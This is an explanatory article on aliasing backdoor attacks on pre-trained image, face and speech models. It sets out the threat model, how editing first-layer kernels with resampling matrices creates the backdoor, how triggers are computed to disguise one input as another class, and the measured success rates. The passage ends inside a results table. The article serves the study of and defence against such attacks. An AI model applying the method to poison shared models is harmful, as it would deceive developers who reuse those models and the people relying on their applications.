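# Aliasing backdoor attacks on pre-trained models

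## Pre-trained models, backdoors and aliasing

An aliasing backdoor is a hidden change to the weights of a neural network that lets an attacker steer any model later built from that network. The change is made in a layer, usually the first, that keeps only some of the values it computes. It exploits aliasing, the distortion caused by sampling a signal too coarsely. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2023) described the attack in *Aliasing Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium, and tested it on networks that classify images, recognise faces and transcribe speech. The attack depends on developers sharing and reusing trained networks, and on a result about sampling that dates back to telegraph engineering in the 1920s.

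### Reusing trained networks

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A large network needs many examples and a lot of computing time, and most developers have neither, so they use transfer learning. They download a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on a large dataset, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own smaller dataset.

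Pre-trained models appeal to developers who have little data of their own. Some of the vision models that Wei and colleagues attacked were trained on JFT-300M, a private collection of roughly 300 million images. The tasks they adapted models to had far less data: 3,680 training photographs of cats and dogs in 37 classes, 3,500 photographs of 500 people, and five hours of recorded speech. A developer with 3,680 photographs could not train a competitive classifier from scratch, but can adapt a good pre-trained model in an afternoon.

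Developers commonly fine-tune a pre-trained model in one of two ways. In fixed-feature fine-tuning, they freeze every layer except the last, which maps the network's internal description of an input to their own classes. In full-network fine-tuning, they let training adjust all layers. The choice matters for an attack on the first layer, because fixed-feature fine-tuning leaves that layer exactly as downloaded, including any malicious change. Full-network fine-tuning could in principle undo such a change, but only experiments can show whether it does.

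Developers also have few ways to check the models they download. Wei and colleagues point out that some pre-training datasets are private and others are too large for most users to obtain and process, so users can seldom repeat the supplier's reported accuracy tests. Instead, they judge a model by how well it performs on their own task after fine-tuning.

### Backdoors and the attacker's position

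A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that leaves it working normally on ordinary inputs but lets an attacker control its output on inputs that carry a trigger. In the textbook example, a face recogniser identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as the same person. Ordinary test photographs contain no trigger, so the model passes its accuracy tests. In the aliasing backdoor, the trigger is a faint pattern that the attacker computes anew for each input, rather than a fixed object like the sunglasses. The attacker chooses the pattern so that the network will confuse the input with an example of whatever class the attacker wants.

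A threat model describes what an attacker can see and do. In Wei and colleagues' threat model, the attacker downloads a popular pre-trained model from a public repository such as Hugging Face and has full access to its architecture and weights. The attacker edits the weights and uploads the altered copy. A victim finds that copy, fine-tunes it, is satisfied with its accuracy and builds it into an application. The attacker then submits altered inputs to the application, with the same access as any other user.

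When editing the weights, the attacker knows nothing about the victim's task, including its classes, any examples from them, or how the victim will fine-tune the model. Wei and colleagues call these assumptions stricter and more realistic than those of any earlier backdoor attack. The claim holds for the editing stage, but the attacker needs more later. To disguise one person as another, the attacker must have at least one photograph of the person to imitate, and does better with several to choose from. Photographs of public figures are available online. Wei and colleagues say that these photographs need not resemble the victim's data, but in their image experiments they took them from the test portion of the same dataset they had used to fine-tune the victim's model. Those experiments therefore don't show how well the attack works with pictures from elsewhere.

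The threat model also assumes that someone adopts the altered copy. Wei and colleagues kept their backdoored models in a closed laboratory setting for good ethical reasons, so their work does not measure how readily such a copy would spread.

### Sampling and aliasing

Sampling a signal means recording its value at regular intervals. Subsampling means keeping only some of the recorded values, such as every second pixel of an image. The Nyquist-Shannon theorem states that the sampling rate must be at least twice the signal's highest frequency to preserve all the information in the signal. Coarse sampling therefore preserves only slow variation.

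Take the sequence

1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1.

It completes one full cycle every two positions, so the theorem asks for at least one sample per position. Reading every second value supplies half of that, and the result is

1, 1, 1.

Subsampling has turned a rapid oscillation into a constant. The output is the same as it would be for 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, a sequence with no oscillation. Starting one position later gives −1, −1, −1, which misrepresents the original just as badly. This effect, in which fine detail reappears as coarse structure that the original did not contain, is called aliasing.

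The standard remedy is to remove the fine detail with a low-pass filter before subsampling. The simplest such filter is averaging. Each neighbouring pair in the sequence above averages to 0, so averaging first and then subsampling gives 0, 0, 0. This output correctly shows that the sequence has no slow component, and it omits the oscillation instead of misrepresenting it.

The same thing looks like this in terms of frequencies. Let X[k] stand for the amount of the frequency that completes k cycles over the six positions (formally, the sequence's discrete Fourier transform). After subsampling by two, the new amounts are

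X′[k] = ½ (X[k] + X[k + 3]).

The only nonzero coefficient is X[0] = 6 for the constant sequence and X[3] = 6 for the alternating sequence, and both give X′[0] = 3. Subsampling has added two frequencies together, and no later calculation on the output can separate them. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, show that when an image is subsampled by a factor r in each direction, every frequency in the smaller image is an average of r² frequencies of the original, only one of which belongs there.

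Attackers can exploit subsampling because the system ignores part of its input. If a system reads only the first, third and fifth of six values, those three completely determine the output. An attacker who wants the output 5, 5, 5 from a sequence of zeros needs to change only those three values. When an image is subsampled by a factor of 16 in each direction, the system reads one pixel in 256, so an attacker could control the entire small image by changing about 0.4 per cent of the large one. The attacker has to change the right pixels, though. Wei and colleagues stress that each subsampling rate reads different positions, so a pattern made for one rate fails at another.

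Averaging first removes most of this advantage. To raise the average of a pair from 0 to 5, the attacker must raise both values by 5, or one of them by 10. To raise the average of a 16 × 16 block, the attacker must visibly change the block.

### Strided layers

Many neural networks subsample inside their convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a kernel, which is a small set of weights, across the input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. A typical layer applies dozens or hundreds of kernels, and the results of each form one output channel. The stride is the distance the kernel moves between positions. A layer with a stride of 1 computes a result at every position, while a strided layer, which has a stride of 2 or more, skips some.

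Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, write the strided convolution of an input x with a kernel w and a stride d as

(x ∗ w)↓d [n] = Σℓ x[ℓ] · w[dn − ℓ].

The left-hand side describes convolving at every position and then keeping every d-th result. Real software computes only the results it keeps, but the output is the same, so a strided layer is equivalent to a convolution followed by subsampling.

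*Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same split to max-pooling, which takes the largest value in each block, in a small example. For the input 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, with blocks of two, the maxima at every position are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and keeping every second one leaves 1, 3, 5. If the input is shifted by one position, the maxima become 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and keeping every second one leaves 2, 4, 6, none of which were in the earlier output. The maxima only moved along by one, so the problem comes from the subsampling.

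Whether a strided layer of a given architecture aliases depends on its weights. With a stride of 2, a kernel with weights ½ and ½ averages pairs of values in the alternating sequence and returns 0, 0, 0. A kernel with weights 1 and 0 copies every second value and returns 1, 1, 1. Wei and colleagues explain that an attacker cannot take over the layer's output in an ordinary trained network just by changing a few pixels, because the kernel mixes neighbouring values to some extent. Their attack therefore edits the kernel first, to make the layer easier to manipulate in this way.

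Such layers usually come first in a network, where they shrink the input before most of the computation. ResNet, a widely used family of convolutional networks for images, starts with a convolution of stride 2. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which is called patch embedding. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) note in *Alias-Free ViT* that this is equivalent to a convolution whose kernel size and stride both equal the patch width. Wav2Vec2, a speech model, starts with a stride of 5 on raw audio. The table gives the strides that Wei and colleagues list for the models they attacked, and the last column is calculated from those strides.

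| Model | Input | Stride | Positions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, -50 and -101 | 224 × 224 pixels | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| FaceNet (face recognition) | 160 × 160 pixels | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| ViT-B/8 | 224 × 224 pixels | 8 | 1 in 64 |
| ViT-S/16 | 224 × 224 or 384 × 384 pixels | 16 | 1 in 256 |
| Wav2Vec2 base | 16,000 audio samples per second | 5 | 1 in 5 |

The last column counts results of the convolution, not pixels. A ViT reads every pixel, since its patches cover the whole image, but it doesn't compute results for the positions in between, where the kernel would straddle two or more patches. For Wav2Vec2, a stride of 5 leaves 3,200 results per second in each channel. By the Nyquist-Shannon condition, that is enough for frequencies up to 1,600 hertz, but speech contains many higher frequencies.

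None of these networks puts a low-pass filter before the subsampling. Early convolutional networks had a rough one, because they shrank their inputs by average pooling, which replaces each block with its mean. According to Ribeiro and Schön, average pooling gave way to max-pooling, which scored better on the tasks of the time, and then to strided convolutions. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, observed that filtering before subsampling is the textbook solution and that most modern networks omit this step. Michaeli and Soudry calculate that, in a vision transformer, a single filter strong enough for a stride of p must cut off everything above 1/p of the frequency range. For large patches, this removes most of the fine detail that the network could otherwise learn from.

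### Aliasing in networks that nobody has altered

Ordinary trained networks alias, and researchers knew this well before anyone used it to build a backdoor. The classic demonstration is *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018). Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard image-classification dataset, and counted how often a network's top answer changed when they moved each photograph by one pixel. They used the same shift for every photograph rather than searching for a harmful one. When they cropped the photographs as in training, ResNet-50's top answer changed for 6 per cent of them in one published version of the network and 14 per cent in another. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, the rate approached 30 per cent for some networks.

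Azulay and Weiss explain this by the network's strides, which multiply across its subsampling steps. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks they tested, the combined stride is 60 in each direction. The network's internal representation of an image can therefore shift with the image only when the shift is a multiple of 60 pixels in each direction, which is true of one shift in 3,600. As a check, they trained a small network without subsampling, and its answers did not change when images were shifted, at about the same accuracy.

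Two of their other findings make the result less relevant to an attack on the first layer. When they trained classifiers on the output of early layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5 per cent of predictions, and the rate rose with depth, so the damage builds up over many layers. Shifts also changed almost no predictions for photographs that resembled the training images, which means that part of the sensitivity comes from the training data and only part from the strides.

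Newer designs than the networks Azulay and Weiss tested still show the effect, though often in a milder form. Michaeli and Soudry shifted images by random whole numbers of pixels and found that the prediction of XCiT, a type of vision transformer, stayed the same 84 per cent of the time for a very small version and 91 per cent for a larger one. When an adversary picked the worst shift for each image, the larger version's accuracy fell from 82 to 71 per cent. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that even modified networks of the older VGG type retain a slight, periodic sensitivity to shifts, with accuracy peaking whenever the shift matches the pooling stride. This pattern is hard to explain by anything but subsampling.

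The patch grid of current vision transformers causes a related instability. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) measures it in DINOv2 and DINOv3, two general-purpose image models. Averaging each model's outputs over four runs, each with the grid in a different position, raised the score for labelling every pixel of an image by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points. Some of that gain is unrelated to the grid, since four runs with ordinary shifts accounted for about half of a 0.6-point improvement in a controlled comparison on street scenes.

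All these studies infer aliasing from changes in a network's outputs. Ribeiro and Schön looked for it directly, at the seven places where a 34-layer ResNet subsamples. For each frequency in the subsampled signal, they checked which of the original frequencies had contributed to it appreciably. Roughly half of the frequencies contained contributions from other frequencies, mostly in the later layers. The early layers had more frequencies that were weak.

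Aliasing seemed to matter surprisingly little. The share of aliased frequencies was nearly the same for images the network classified correctly and images it got wrong. It was only slightly higher for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake in an unmodified network, and Ribeiro and Schön concluded that aliasing is probably not the main weakness such attacks exploit. They also trained a ResNet to tell 400 oscillation patterns apart, a task that aliasing ought to ruin. It reached 99 per cent accuracy although more than half of its internal frequencies were aliased. When the patterns were noisy, adding channels helped but adding layers did not. Ribeiro and Schön suggest that channels distort the signal in different ways, so the network can recover from several channels what it could not recover from one.

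This tolerance helps an attacker. If networks work well despite a great deal of aliasing, adding somewhat more in the first layer need not noticeably lower the accuracy a victim measures. Wei and colleagues' attack relies on this, because on ordinary inputs the extra aliasing amounts to meaningless noise, to which trained networks are fairly robust.

### The mathematics of a strided layer

Haider and colleagues turn the observation about channels into algebra. They treat all the kernels w₁, …, w_M of a strided layer together and ask how far the layer can shrink or stretch an input. The answer takes the form of two numbers, A and B, such that for every input x

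A‖x‖² ≤ Σj ‖(x ∗ wj)↓d‖² ≤ B‖x‖².

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared values of x. If A is greater than zero, no two inputs give the same output, so one could reconstruct the input from the output. If A equals B, the layer preserves all distances up to a constant factor, which is the most stable behaviour possible.

The alternating sequence shows how several channels can achieve this. Suppose a layer of stride 2 has one kernel that adds each pair of values and one that subtracts them, with both results divided by √2. For the constant sequence 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, the adding channel outputs √2 three times and the subtracting channel outputs zeros. For the alternating sequence, the two channels' outputs are swapped. The layer subsamples as coarsely as before, but its outputs still distinguish the two sequences, and each sequence's sum of squares is 6 in both the input and the output. In this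 layer A = B = 1.

For the general case Haider and colleagues define a set of aliasing terms. Write ŵj[k] for the response of kernel j to frequency k, and L for the length of the input. The n-th term is

Gn[k] = (1/d) Σj ŵj[k] · ŵj[k − nL/d]*,

where the star marks the complex conjugate. G₀ measures how strongly the kernels together respond to each frequency. The terms G₁ to G(d−1) measure how far the kernels respond in the same way to frequencies that subsampling will add together. Their central result is that A equals B exactly when G₀ is the same at every frequency and all the other terms are zero. In the example with two kernels, the contributions of the adding and the subtracting kernel to G₁ cancel. Each channel aliases if taken alone, and the layer as a whole does not.

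Haider and colleagues do not discuss backdoors, but the inequality implies that an aliasing backdoor attack needs a layer with a small A, in which quite different inputs can give similar outputs. The attacker wants an altered picture of person P to give nearly the same layer output as a picture of person Q while still looking like P. If A and B are close together, nearly equal outputs imply nearly equal inputs, so the altered picture would have to look like Q.

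Even when A is small, whether the attack works depends on which differences the layer suppresses. A layer with only an averaging kernel has A = 0, but it suppresses fine detail, so a picture that matches Q's averages will look like Q from a distance. A layer that copies every sixteenth pixel suppresses all the pixels in between, so a picture can match Q at the copied pixels and still look like P. Some layers have A = 0 whatever their weights. For example, a patch embedding that turns the 768 colour values of a 16 × 16 patch into fewer than 768 numbers must send some different patches to the same output.

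Haider and colleagues also calculate how much aliasing a layer has before training, when its weights are random. If the kernel length is a multiple of the stride, the aliasing terms average out to zero over many random layers, though any particular layer still has some. With suitably scaled weights, the variance of each term lies between 1/M and 2/M, where M is the number of channels. That is 0.125 to 0.25 for 8 channels and 0.004 to 0.008 for 256. More channels mean less aliasing, which fits what Ribeiro and Schön saw in their experiment with oscillations.

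These results cover one-dimensional kernels, which suit audio better than images, and random weights, which training changes. Haider and colleagues also propose a penalty that pushes the aliasing terms towards zero during training. It worked almost perfectly on single layers within 250 steps, but they have not tried it on a large network.

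## How the backdoor is built and triggered

An aliasing backdoor needs a first layer that suppresses most of the difference between two inputs. Wei and colleagues create one by editing the kernels of an existing layer. The attacker makes these edits before publishing the model, and later computes a trigger for each input they want to disguise.

### Editing the kernel

Suppose a kernel has n weights, written as a row w, and lies over a block of n input values, written as a column v. Its output is the product wv. The attacker replaces w with

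w′ = wP,

where P is an n × n matrix, the resampling matrix. Because (wP)v = w(Pv), the edited kernel gives for the block v exactly what the original kernel would give for the block Pv. The attacker has in effect inserted a processing step in front of the layer without adding anything to the network. The published file contains only the product w′, in the same place and with the same number of weights as before, so the architecture shows no sign of the edit, though the values of the weights may.

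In the basic version of the attack, P subsamples the block, then upsamples it to its original size. Subsampling keeps a few of the n values, and upsampling fills the gaps by copying the nearest remaining value. Pv is therefore a coarse version of the block, like a thumbnail enlarged to full size.

In an invented toy example, the kernel w = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) averages three values. P keeps only the middle value of each block and copies it to the other two places, so every row of P is (0, 1, 0). Then w′ = (0, 1, 0), and the edited kernel returns the middle value instead of their average.

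| Block v | Resampled block Pv | Original kernel | Edited kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12 | 11, 11, 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 10, 41, 12 | 41, 41, 41 | 21 | 41 |
| 40, 11, 42 | 11, 11, 11 | 31 | 11 |

The two kernels give the same output on the smooth block in the first row. Raising the middle value by 30 increases the original kernel's output by 10 and the edited kernel's by 30. Raising the two outer values by 30 increases the original kernel's output by 20 and doesn't change the edited kernel's. An attacker can use both effects, because the middle value alone now determines the output and the outer values can be anything.

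### Ordinary inputs and chosen pixels

Each row of P sums to one, so P leaves a block of equal values unchanged. The edited kernel therefore gives the same output as the original on any flat part of an image. On other blocks, the outputs differ by w(Pv − v), which is small where neighbouring values are similar, as they are in most of a photograph and much of a sound recording with thousands of samples per second. The outputs can differ more at a sharp edge. For the block 10, 10, 40, the original kernel gives 20 and the edited one gives 10. These errors occur wherever an ordinary input has fine detail, but they do not form a picture of anything, so trained networks tolerate them as noise.

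On a triggered input, the errors add up. Suppose the attacker wants the source block 10, 11, 12 to give the same output as the target block 40, 41, 42. Both kernels output 41 for the target block. With the original kernel, the smallest sufficient change, measured by the sum of its squares, adds 30 to all three source values. This turns the source block into the target block, so the input no longer looks like the source. With the edited kernel, the attacker only needs to add 30 to the middle value, which reduces the sum of squares from 2,700 to 900 and leaves the other two source values unchanged.

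The same calculation works for any kernel. The smallest change that moves the output by t has a sum of squares of t² / ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. An averaging kernel spreads its weight evenly, which gives the lowest possible ‖w‖², 1/n. Putting all that weight on one value raises ‖w‖² to 1, so the sum of squares of the change becomes n times smaller. A real layer has many kernels, and an altered input has to produce the intended output from all of them at once, so the actual reduction depends on whether their heavy weights fall on the same pixels.

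In terms of frequencies, the edit removes a filter. The averaging kernel shrinks the alternating sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 to a third of its height before the stride discards any positions. The edited kernel passes the sequence at full height, so all of it can alias. Trained kernels vary in how much fine detail they suppress, but the edit can remove any protection against aliasing that they provide.

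Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, had already given this account of leverage for the software that shrinks pictures before a network receives them. They observed that an attacker needs to control only the pixels with a high weight, and bounded the share r of pixels that count at all by

r ≤ (σh σv) / (βh βv).

Here σ is the width of the kernel and β is the distance it moves at each step, horizontally and vertically. A 3 × 3 kernel that moves two pixels at a time gives a bound of 9/4, so every pixel can affect the output. If an edit concentrates that kernel's weight on one pixel, the bound drops to 1/4.

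Networks with built-in anti-aliasing filters may not have one at the first strided convolution, the layer an aliasing backdoor normally occupies. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* adds filters to the later subsampling steps of ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet, but leaves this first layer unchanged because running it at full resolution would take too much computation.

### Why one matrix does not suit every layer

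The toy matrix P would ruin a real network because it can disable the edge-detecting kernels that trained first layers usually contain. A simple edge kernel, (−1, 0, 1), subtracts the first value of a block from the third, so it gives 2 for the block 10, 11, 12. Multiplying this kernel by the toy P gives (0, 0, 0), which returns 0 for every input. A usable P has to discard enough of the block for the attack to work while keeping enough for the later layers to use.

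A milder matrix keeps the first and third values and replaces the middle value with a copy of the first. Its rows are (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It leaves the edge kernel unchanged and turns the averaging kernel into (2/3, 0, 1/3), which gives 10.7 instead of 11 for the smooth block.

The stride determines how much this matrix helps the attacker. With a stride of 2, the blocks cover positions 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. The matrix keeps the two ends of each block, which are positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The even positions have no effect on the output, and most of the odd ones feed two outputs each. With a stride of 3, the blocks cover positions 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. The matrix then keeps positions 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, and each feeds only one output. The attacker therefore has to change two thirds of the signal instead of half, and each change has less effect.

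A backdoored layer has two sources of aliasing, one inside the blocks and one between them, and the attack works only if they fit together. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a 3 × 3 block and a stride of 2, where P keeps four values placed symmetrically around the centre. They note that with a stride of 3, the same input change would affect only one element of the output.

An attacker who designs P by hand must therefore make a new one for each combination of kernel size and stride, and the models that Wei and colleagues attacked have strides from 2 to 16. A hand-designed P is also not fitted to the weights it multiplies. Two networks with identical first-layer dimensions may tolerate different amounts of distortion, and the attacker would have to guess how much each can tolerate.

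### Searching for the matrices

Wei and colleagues solve both problems by using a computer to search for the matrices. In this adaptive version, each of the layer's K kernels gets its own matrix, P₁ to P_K, and the search starts from the given model's actual weights and stride.

Two constraints limit the search. Every row of a matrix must sum to one, and a row may mix only an element and its immediate neighbours. In an image, these are the pixels directly above, below, left and right; in a sound recording, they are the samples just before and after. Adjacent values in real signals tend to be close, so a resampled block stays near the original. The second constraint also leaves far fewer entries to search, because every entry outside the neighbourhood is zero.

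Wei and colleagues write the matrices in a form that makes every permitted entry positive. Each resampled value is then a weighted average, so it always lies between the smallest and largest of the values it came from. The toy P has exact zeros in some permitted entries, so the search can get arbitrarily close to it but never reach it exactly.

The neighbour rule also limits the attacker. A pixel has at most four neighbours, so its value can fill at most five positions in the block, including its own. The resampled block must therefore use at least one pixel in five, which is at least 52 of the 256 pixels in a vision transformer's 16 × 16 patch.

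To measure how strongly they have altered a layer, Wei and colleagues define its aliasing intensity as

D_I = √( Σk ‖Pk − I‖² / (n × K) ).

I is the identity matrix, which would leave the kernel unchanged. If ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, ‖Pk − I‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Pk − I. For the toy matrix, P − I has the rows (−1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1), and its squared entries add up to 4. With n = 3 and K = 1, the aliasing intensity is √(4/3), or about 1.15.

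The intensity is 0 for an unedited layer. Under the two constraints and with positive entries, it stays below √2 (about 1.41), the value for a matrix that replaces every element with one of its neighbours. When Wei and colleagues put no limit on the intensity, their search on a ResNet-50 ended at 1.19, close to the value for the toy matrix. They used 0.8 in their main image-classification tests and 0.4 for face recognition.

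Aliasing intensity indicates how much a layer has changed, not whether the change increases aliasing. For example, a matrix with rows (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/2, 1/2) replaces each of three elements with the average of itself and its neighbours. Its aliasing intensity is about 0.75, nearly the level of the main image tests, yet it reduces aliasing. It turns the averaging kernel into roughly (0.28, 0.44, 0.28), which shrinks the alternating sequence to a ninth of its height, while the original kernel shrinks it to a third. The attack therefore needs something else to steer the change towards a layer that an attacker can exploit.

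The search supplies that direction by rehearsing the attack. It takes two inputs that differ from each other, one in the role of target and one in the role of source, and adjusts a trial input together with the matrices. It has three aims:

- The edited layer's output for the trial input should match the original layer's output for the target.
- The trial input should stay close to the source.
- The matrices should stay close to the identity, so that the model's ordinary performance suffers as little as possible.

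These aims conflict. A trial input can easily match the target's output if it is allowed to become the target, or resemble the source if its output doesn't have to match. Doing both requires changing the layer, and the third aim penalizes every such change. The attacker can adjust the balance, accepting a larger loss of accuracy for a more effective backdoor or the reverse.

The first aim compares the edited layer's output with the original layer's. If both outputs came from the edited layer, the search could reduce the difference by making the layer less responsive to every input. Because the original layer's output is fixed, the edited layer must still be able to produce the kind of signal the rest of the network learned to process.

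### Two inputs in place of a dataset

Wei and colleagues call the two inputs inducing samples. They need not come from the victim's task or the model's training data. In one test, the pair was a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, both from outside the pet dataset used to test the backdoor. In another, the pair was two images of random noise.

The search needs so little data because it only has to determine which elements of a block to favour, given the kernel's size, stride and weights, whereas ordinary training has to learn what cats and dogs look like. Even one pair of images provides plenty of evidence, because the layer applies the same kernels at every position. A first layer with a stride of 2 processes a 224 × 224 image at 12,544 positions, and each position tests the same matrices on different values.

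The search is also quick, since it involves only one layer. On a single graphics card, it took 15 seconds for a ResNet-50 and 61 seconds for a small vision transformer. For each of these models, Wei and colleagues made one backdoor from one pair of inducing samples and used it against four fine-tuning tasks, which is good evidence that the matrices do not depend on the victim's data. A later attack on vision transformers, *DF-LoGiT* (2026), calculates its weight changes directly, without inputs or a search.

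Any two inducing samples will produce a backdoor, but the choice affects the strength of the attack and the model's accuracy. At the same aliasing intensity, pairs of noise images changed the weights less than pairs of faces, flowers or pets did. The resulting models lost less accuracy, but the attack was weaker. With faint triggers, a ResNet-50 backdoor made from noise succeeded less often than one made from the cat and the dog, even though its intensity was higher (1.16 against 0.92). According to Wei and colleagues, a trained layer gives similar outputs for any two noise images, so the search can make them match without altering the layer much. They therefore used meaningful pictures by default.

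### Computing a trigger

The second stage takes place after the victim's application has gone into service. The attacker has a source sample, x_s, such as a photograph of person A, and a target sample, x_t, such as a photograph of person B. The aim is to find a small change δ, the trigger, that makes the first layer respond to A's photograph as it does to B's. Wei and colleagues look for the δ that minimises

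‖f′(x_s + δ) − f′(x_t)‖² + λ ‖φ(x_s + δ) − φ(x_s)‖².

Here f′ is the backdoored first layer, and φ maps an input to a form in which distances roughly match what people notice. The first term measures the mismatch between the two layer outputs. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes visible or audible change. A larger λ makes the trigger fainter but more likely to fail.

The attacker does this calculation in a few seconds on a private copy of the backdoored pre-trained model, without needing access to the internals of the victim's version. The result must be a valid image file, with whole-number pixel values in the normal range.

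For images, φ is the colour values of the pixels. For sound, Wei and colleagues first used a standard measure of loudness across frequency bands, but this tended to mix the spoken command into the song, and a listener could make out the words. They then changed φ to ignore the highest frequencies, which moves the trigger into a range where human hearing is less sensitive.

Matching a network's inner response to a target predates the aliasing backdoor. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a method by Sabour and colleagues that alters a source image until an inner layer of an ordinary network represents it similarly to a chosen target image. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) does the same for any layer and any representation the attacker specifies. Wei and colleagues apply this matching to a layer they have prepared in advance. When they tried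 it on the first layer of an unedited network, the altered pictures showed recognisable features of the target. The toy case would suggest this result, because a layer that responds to every pixel forces the attacker to change every pixel.

The toy case also shows how to construct the smallest perfect trigger. Apart from a constant that cancels out, a convolution's output is a linear function of its input, so the difference between the target and the source can be split into a part that changes the layer's output and a part that doesn't. Adding only the first part to the source makes the layer's output match the target's exactly. For the blocks 10, 11, 12 and 40, 41, 42, the full difference is 30, 30, 30, and the part that changes the edited kernel's output is 0, 30, 0. The attack edits the weights to make this part as small as possible for typical pairs of inputs.

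### Reaching any class of any model

Neither the search for the matrices nor the calculation of the trigger involves a list of classes. The attack reaches any class because of where the edited layer sits. In the networks that Wei and colleagues attacked, everything the model computes about an input passes through that first layer. One can therefore write the victim's whole model as g(f′(x)), where g stands for all the later layers. If f′ gives the same output for the altered source and the target, then

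g(f′(x_s + δ)) = g(f′(x_t)),

whatever g may be. A victim can replace the last layer, invent new classes and retrain everything after the first layer, and the model will still give the altered source the same answer as the target. To aim at another class, the attacker picks another target sample. The model needs no further change.

This argument holds exactly only if the match is exact and the victim does not change the first layer. The penalty on visible change leaves some mismatch, so the later layers must respond in the same way to two slightly different signals. They usually should, since the remaining difference has no particular structure, but this is not guaranteed. Full-network fine-tuning also changes f′ somewhat, so a trigger computed on the attacker's copy no longer fits perfectly. Wei and colleagues still report average success rates about as high as with fixed features.

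The equation also implies a weakness, because the attacker obtains the model's answer for the target sample, and that answer may be wrong. If the victim's face recogniser mistakes a photograph of B for C, a trigger built from that photograph will disguise A as C. An attacker who can query the application can avoid this by submitting the target sample first and checking the result.

An attacker with several examples of the target class can also choose among them to make the trigger fainter. Wei and colleagues pick the candidate with the smallest pixel-by-pixel distance from the source. In the calculation above, the smallest trigger that gives an exact match is part of the difference between source and target, so it cannot be larger than that difference. A target that resembles the source in lighting, pose and background leaves less to change.

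In one example from Wei and colleagues, the attacker disguises a photograph of one athlete as another and can choose between two target photographs of the second man. They measure the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where higher values mean a less visible change. The target at a distance of 55.3 from the source gave 20.0 decibels, and the one at 48.8 gave 21.8. Their conference slides show the same pattern for a cat disguised as a dog, with 21.8 decibels for a dog picture at a distance of 54.1 and 23.5 for one at 44.3. In both examples, the closer target reduced the average squared change to the image by about a third.

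The athletes' photographs also give a rough estimate of how much the edited layer ignores. If they were 160 × 160 pixels, FaceNet's input size, with colour values between 0 and 1, then the squared size of the first trigger was about a quarter of that of the full difference between the two pictures, and the squared size of the second was about a fifth. On that estimate, both triggers left out most of the difference between the pictures.

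This choice helps even when there are only a few candidates. The face experiments used six or seven photographs per person. For speech, the choice made no noticeable difference. Wei and colleagues hid each spoken command in nine different songs and found the result about equally easy to hear in all of them.

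## Measured success on images, faces and speech

Wei and colleagues tested the attack by putting backdoors in widely used pre-trained models, fine-tuning the models as a victim would, and counting how often triggered inputs produced the attacker's intended answer.

### The measures

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the victim's model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines this rate for one fixed target class. Wei and colleagues instead drew a new target class at random for each source image, so a backdoor that reached only a few classes would score badly. Their main image tasks each have 37 or more classes, so chance alone would give a success rate below 3 per cent.

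The enhanced success rate counts only attacks in which the victim's model classifies the target sample correctly. It represents an attacker who first checks each target sample on the application.

Accuracy loss is how much less accurate the backdoored model is than a clean copy after identical fine-tuning. A victim who has only the backdoored model cannot measure this loss. For example, they might see 90 per cent accuracy without knowing that a clean copy would have reached 92.

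For pixel values between 0 and 1, the peak signal-to-noise ratio is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/m),

where m is the average squared change. At 20 decibels, the typical change is a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Each further 10 decibels makes m ten times smaller. Wei and colleagues cite a threshold of 15 decibels from the work of Quiring and colleagues on image scaling, which would allow a typical change of 45 steps.

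The researchers also found that some triggered images looked poor despite a high PSNR, so they gave the triggered images to a clean model and recorded how many it still assigned to the source's class. A clean model, which has no backdoor, should still recognise the source if the trigger is only meaningless noise.

### Image classification

The main image tests used a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, both with an aliasing intensity of 0.8. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned each model on four datasets: Pets, Flowers, and two collections of everyday objects, Caltech101 and Caltech256. They made 100 triggered images for each dataset. In table cells with two numbers, the first is for fixed-feature fine-tuning and the second is for full-network fine-tuning.

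| Model and dataset | Success (%) | Enhanced success (%) | Accuracy loss (points) | PSNR (dB) | Clean model still reports source class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Pets | 77 / 86 | 83.5 / 94.3 | 1.96 / 0.73 | 17.7 | 77 |
| ResNet-50, Flowers | 83 / 70 | 88.3 / 79.3 | 1.29 / 1.48 | 16.7 | 65 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech101 | 78 / 74 | 88.4 / 86.1 | 0.82 / 0.56 | 16.6 | 72 |
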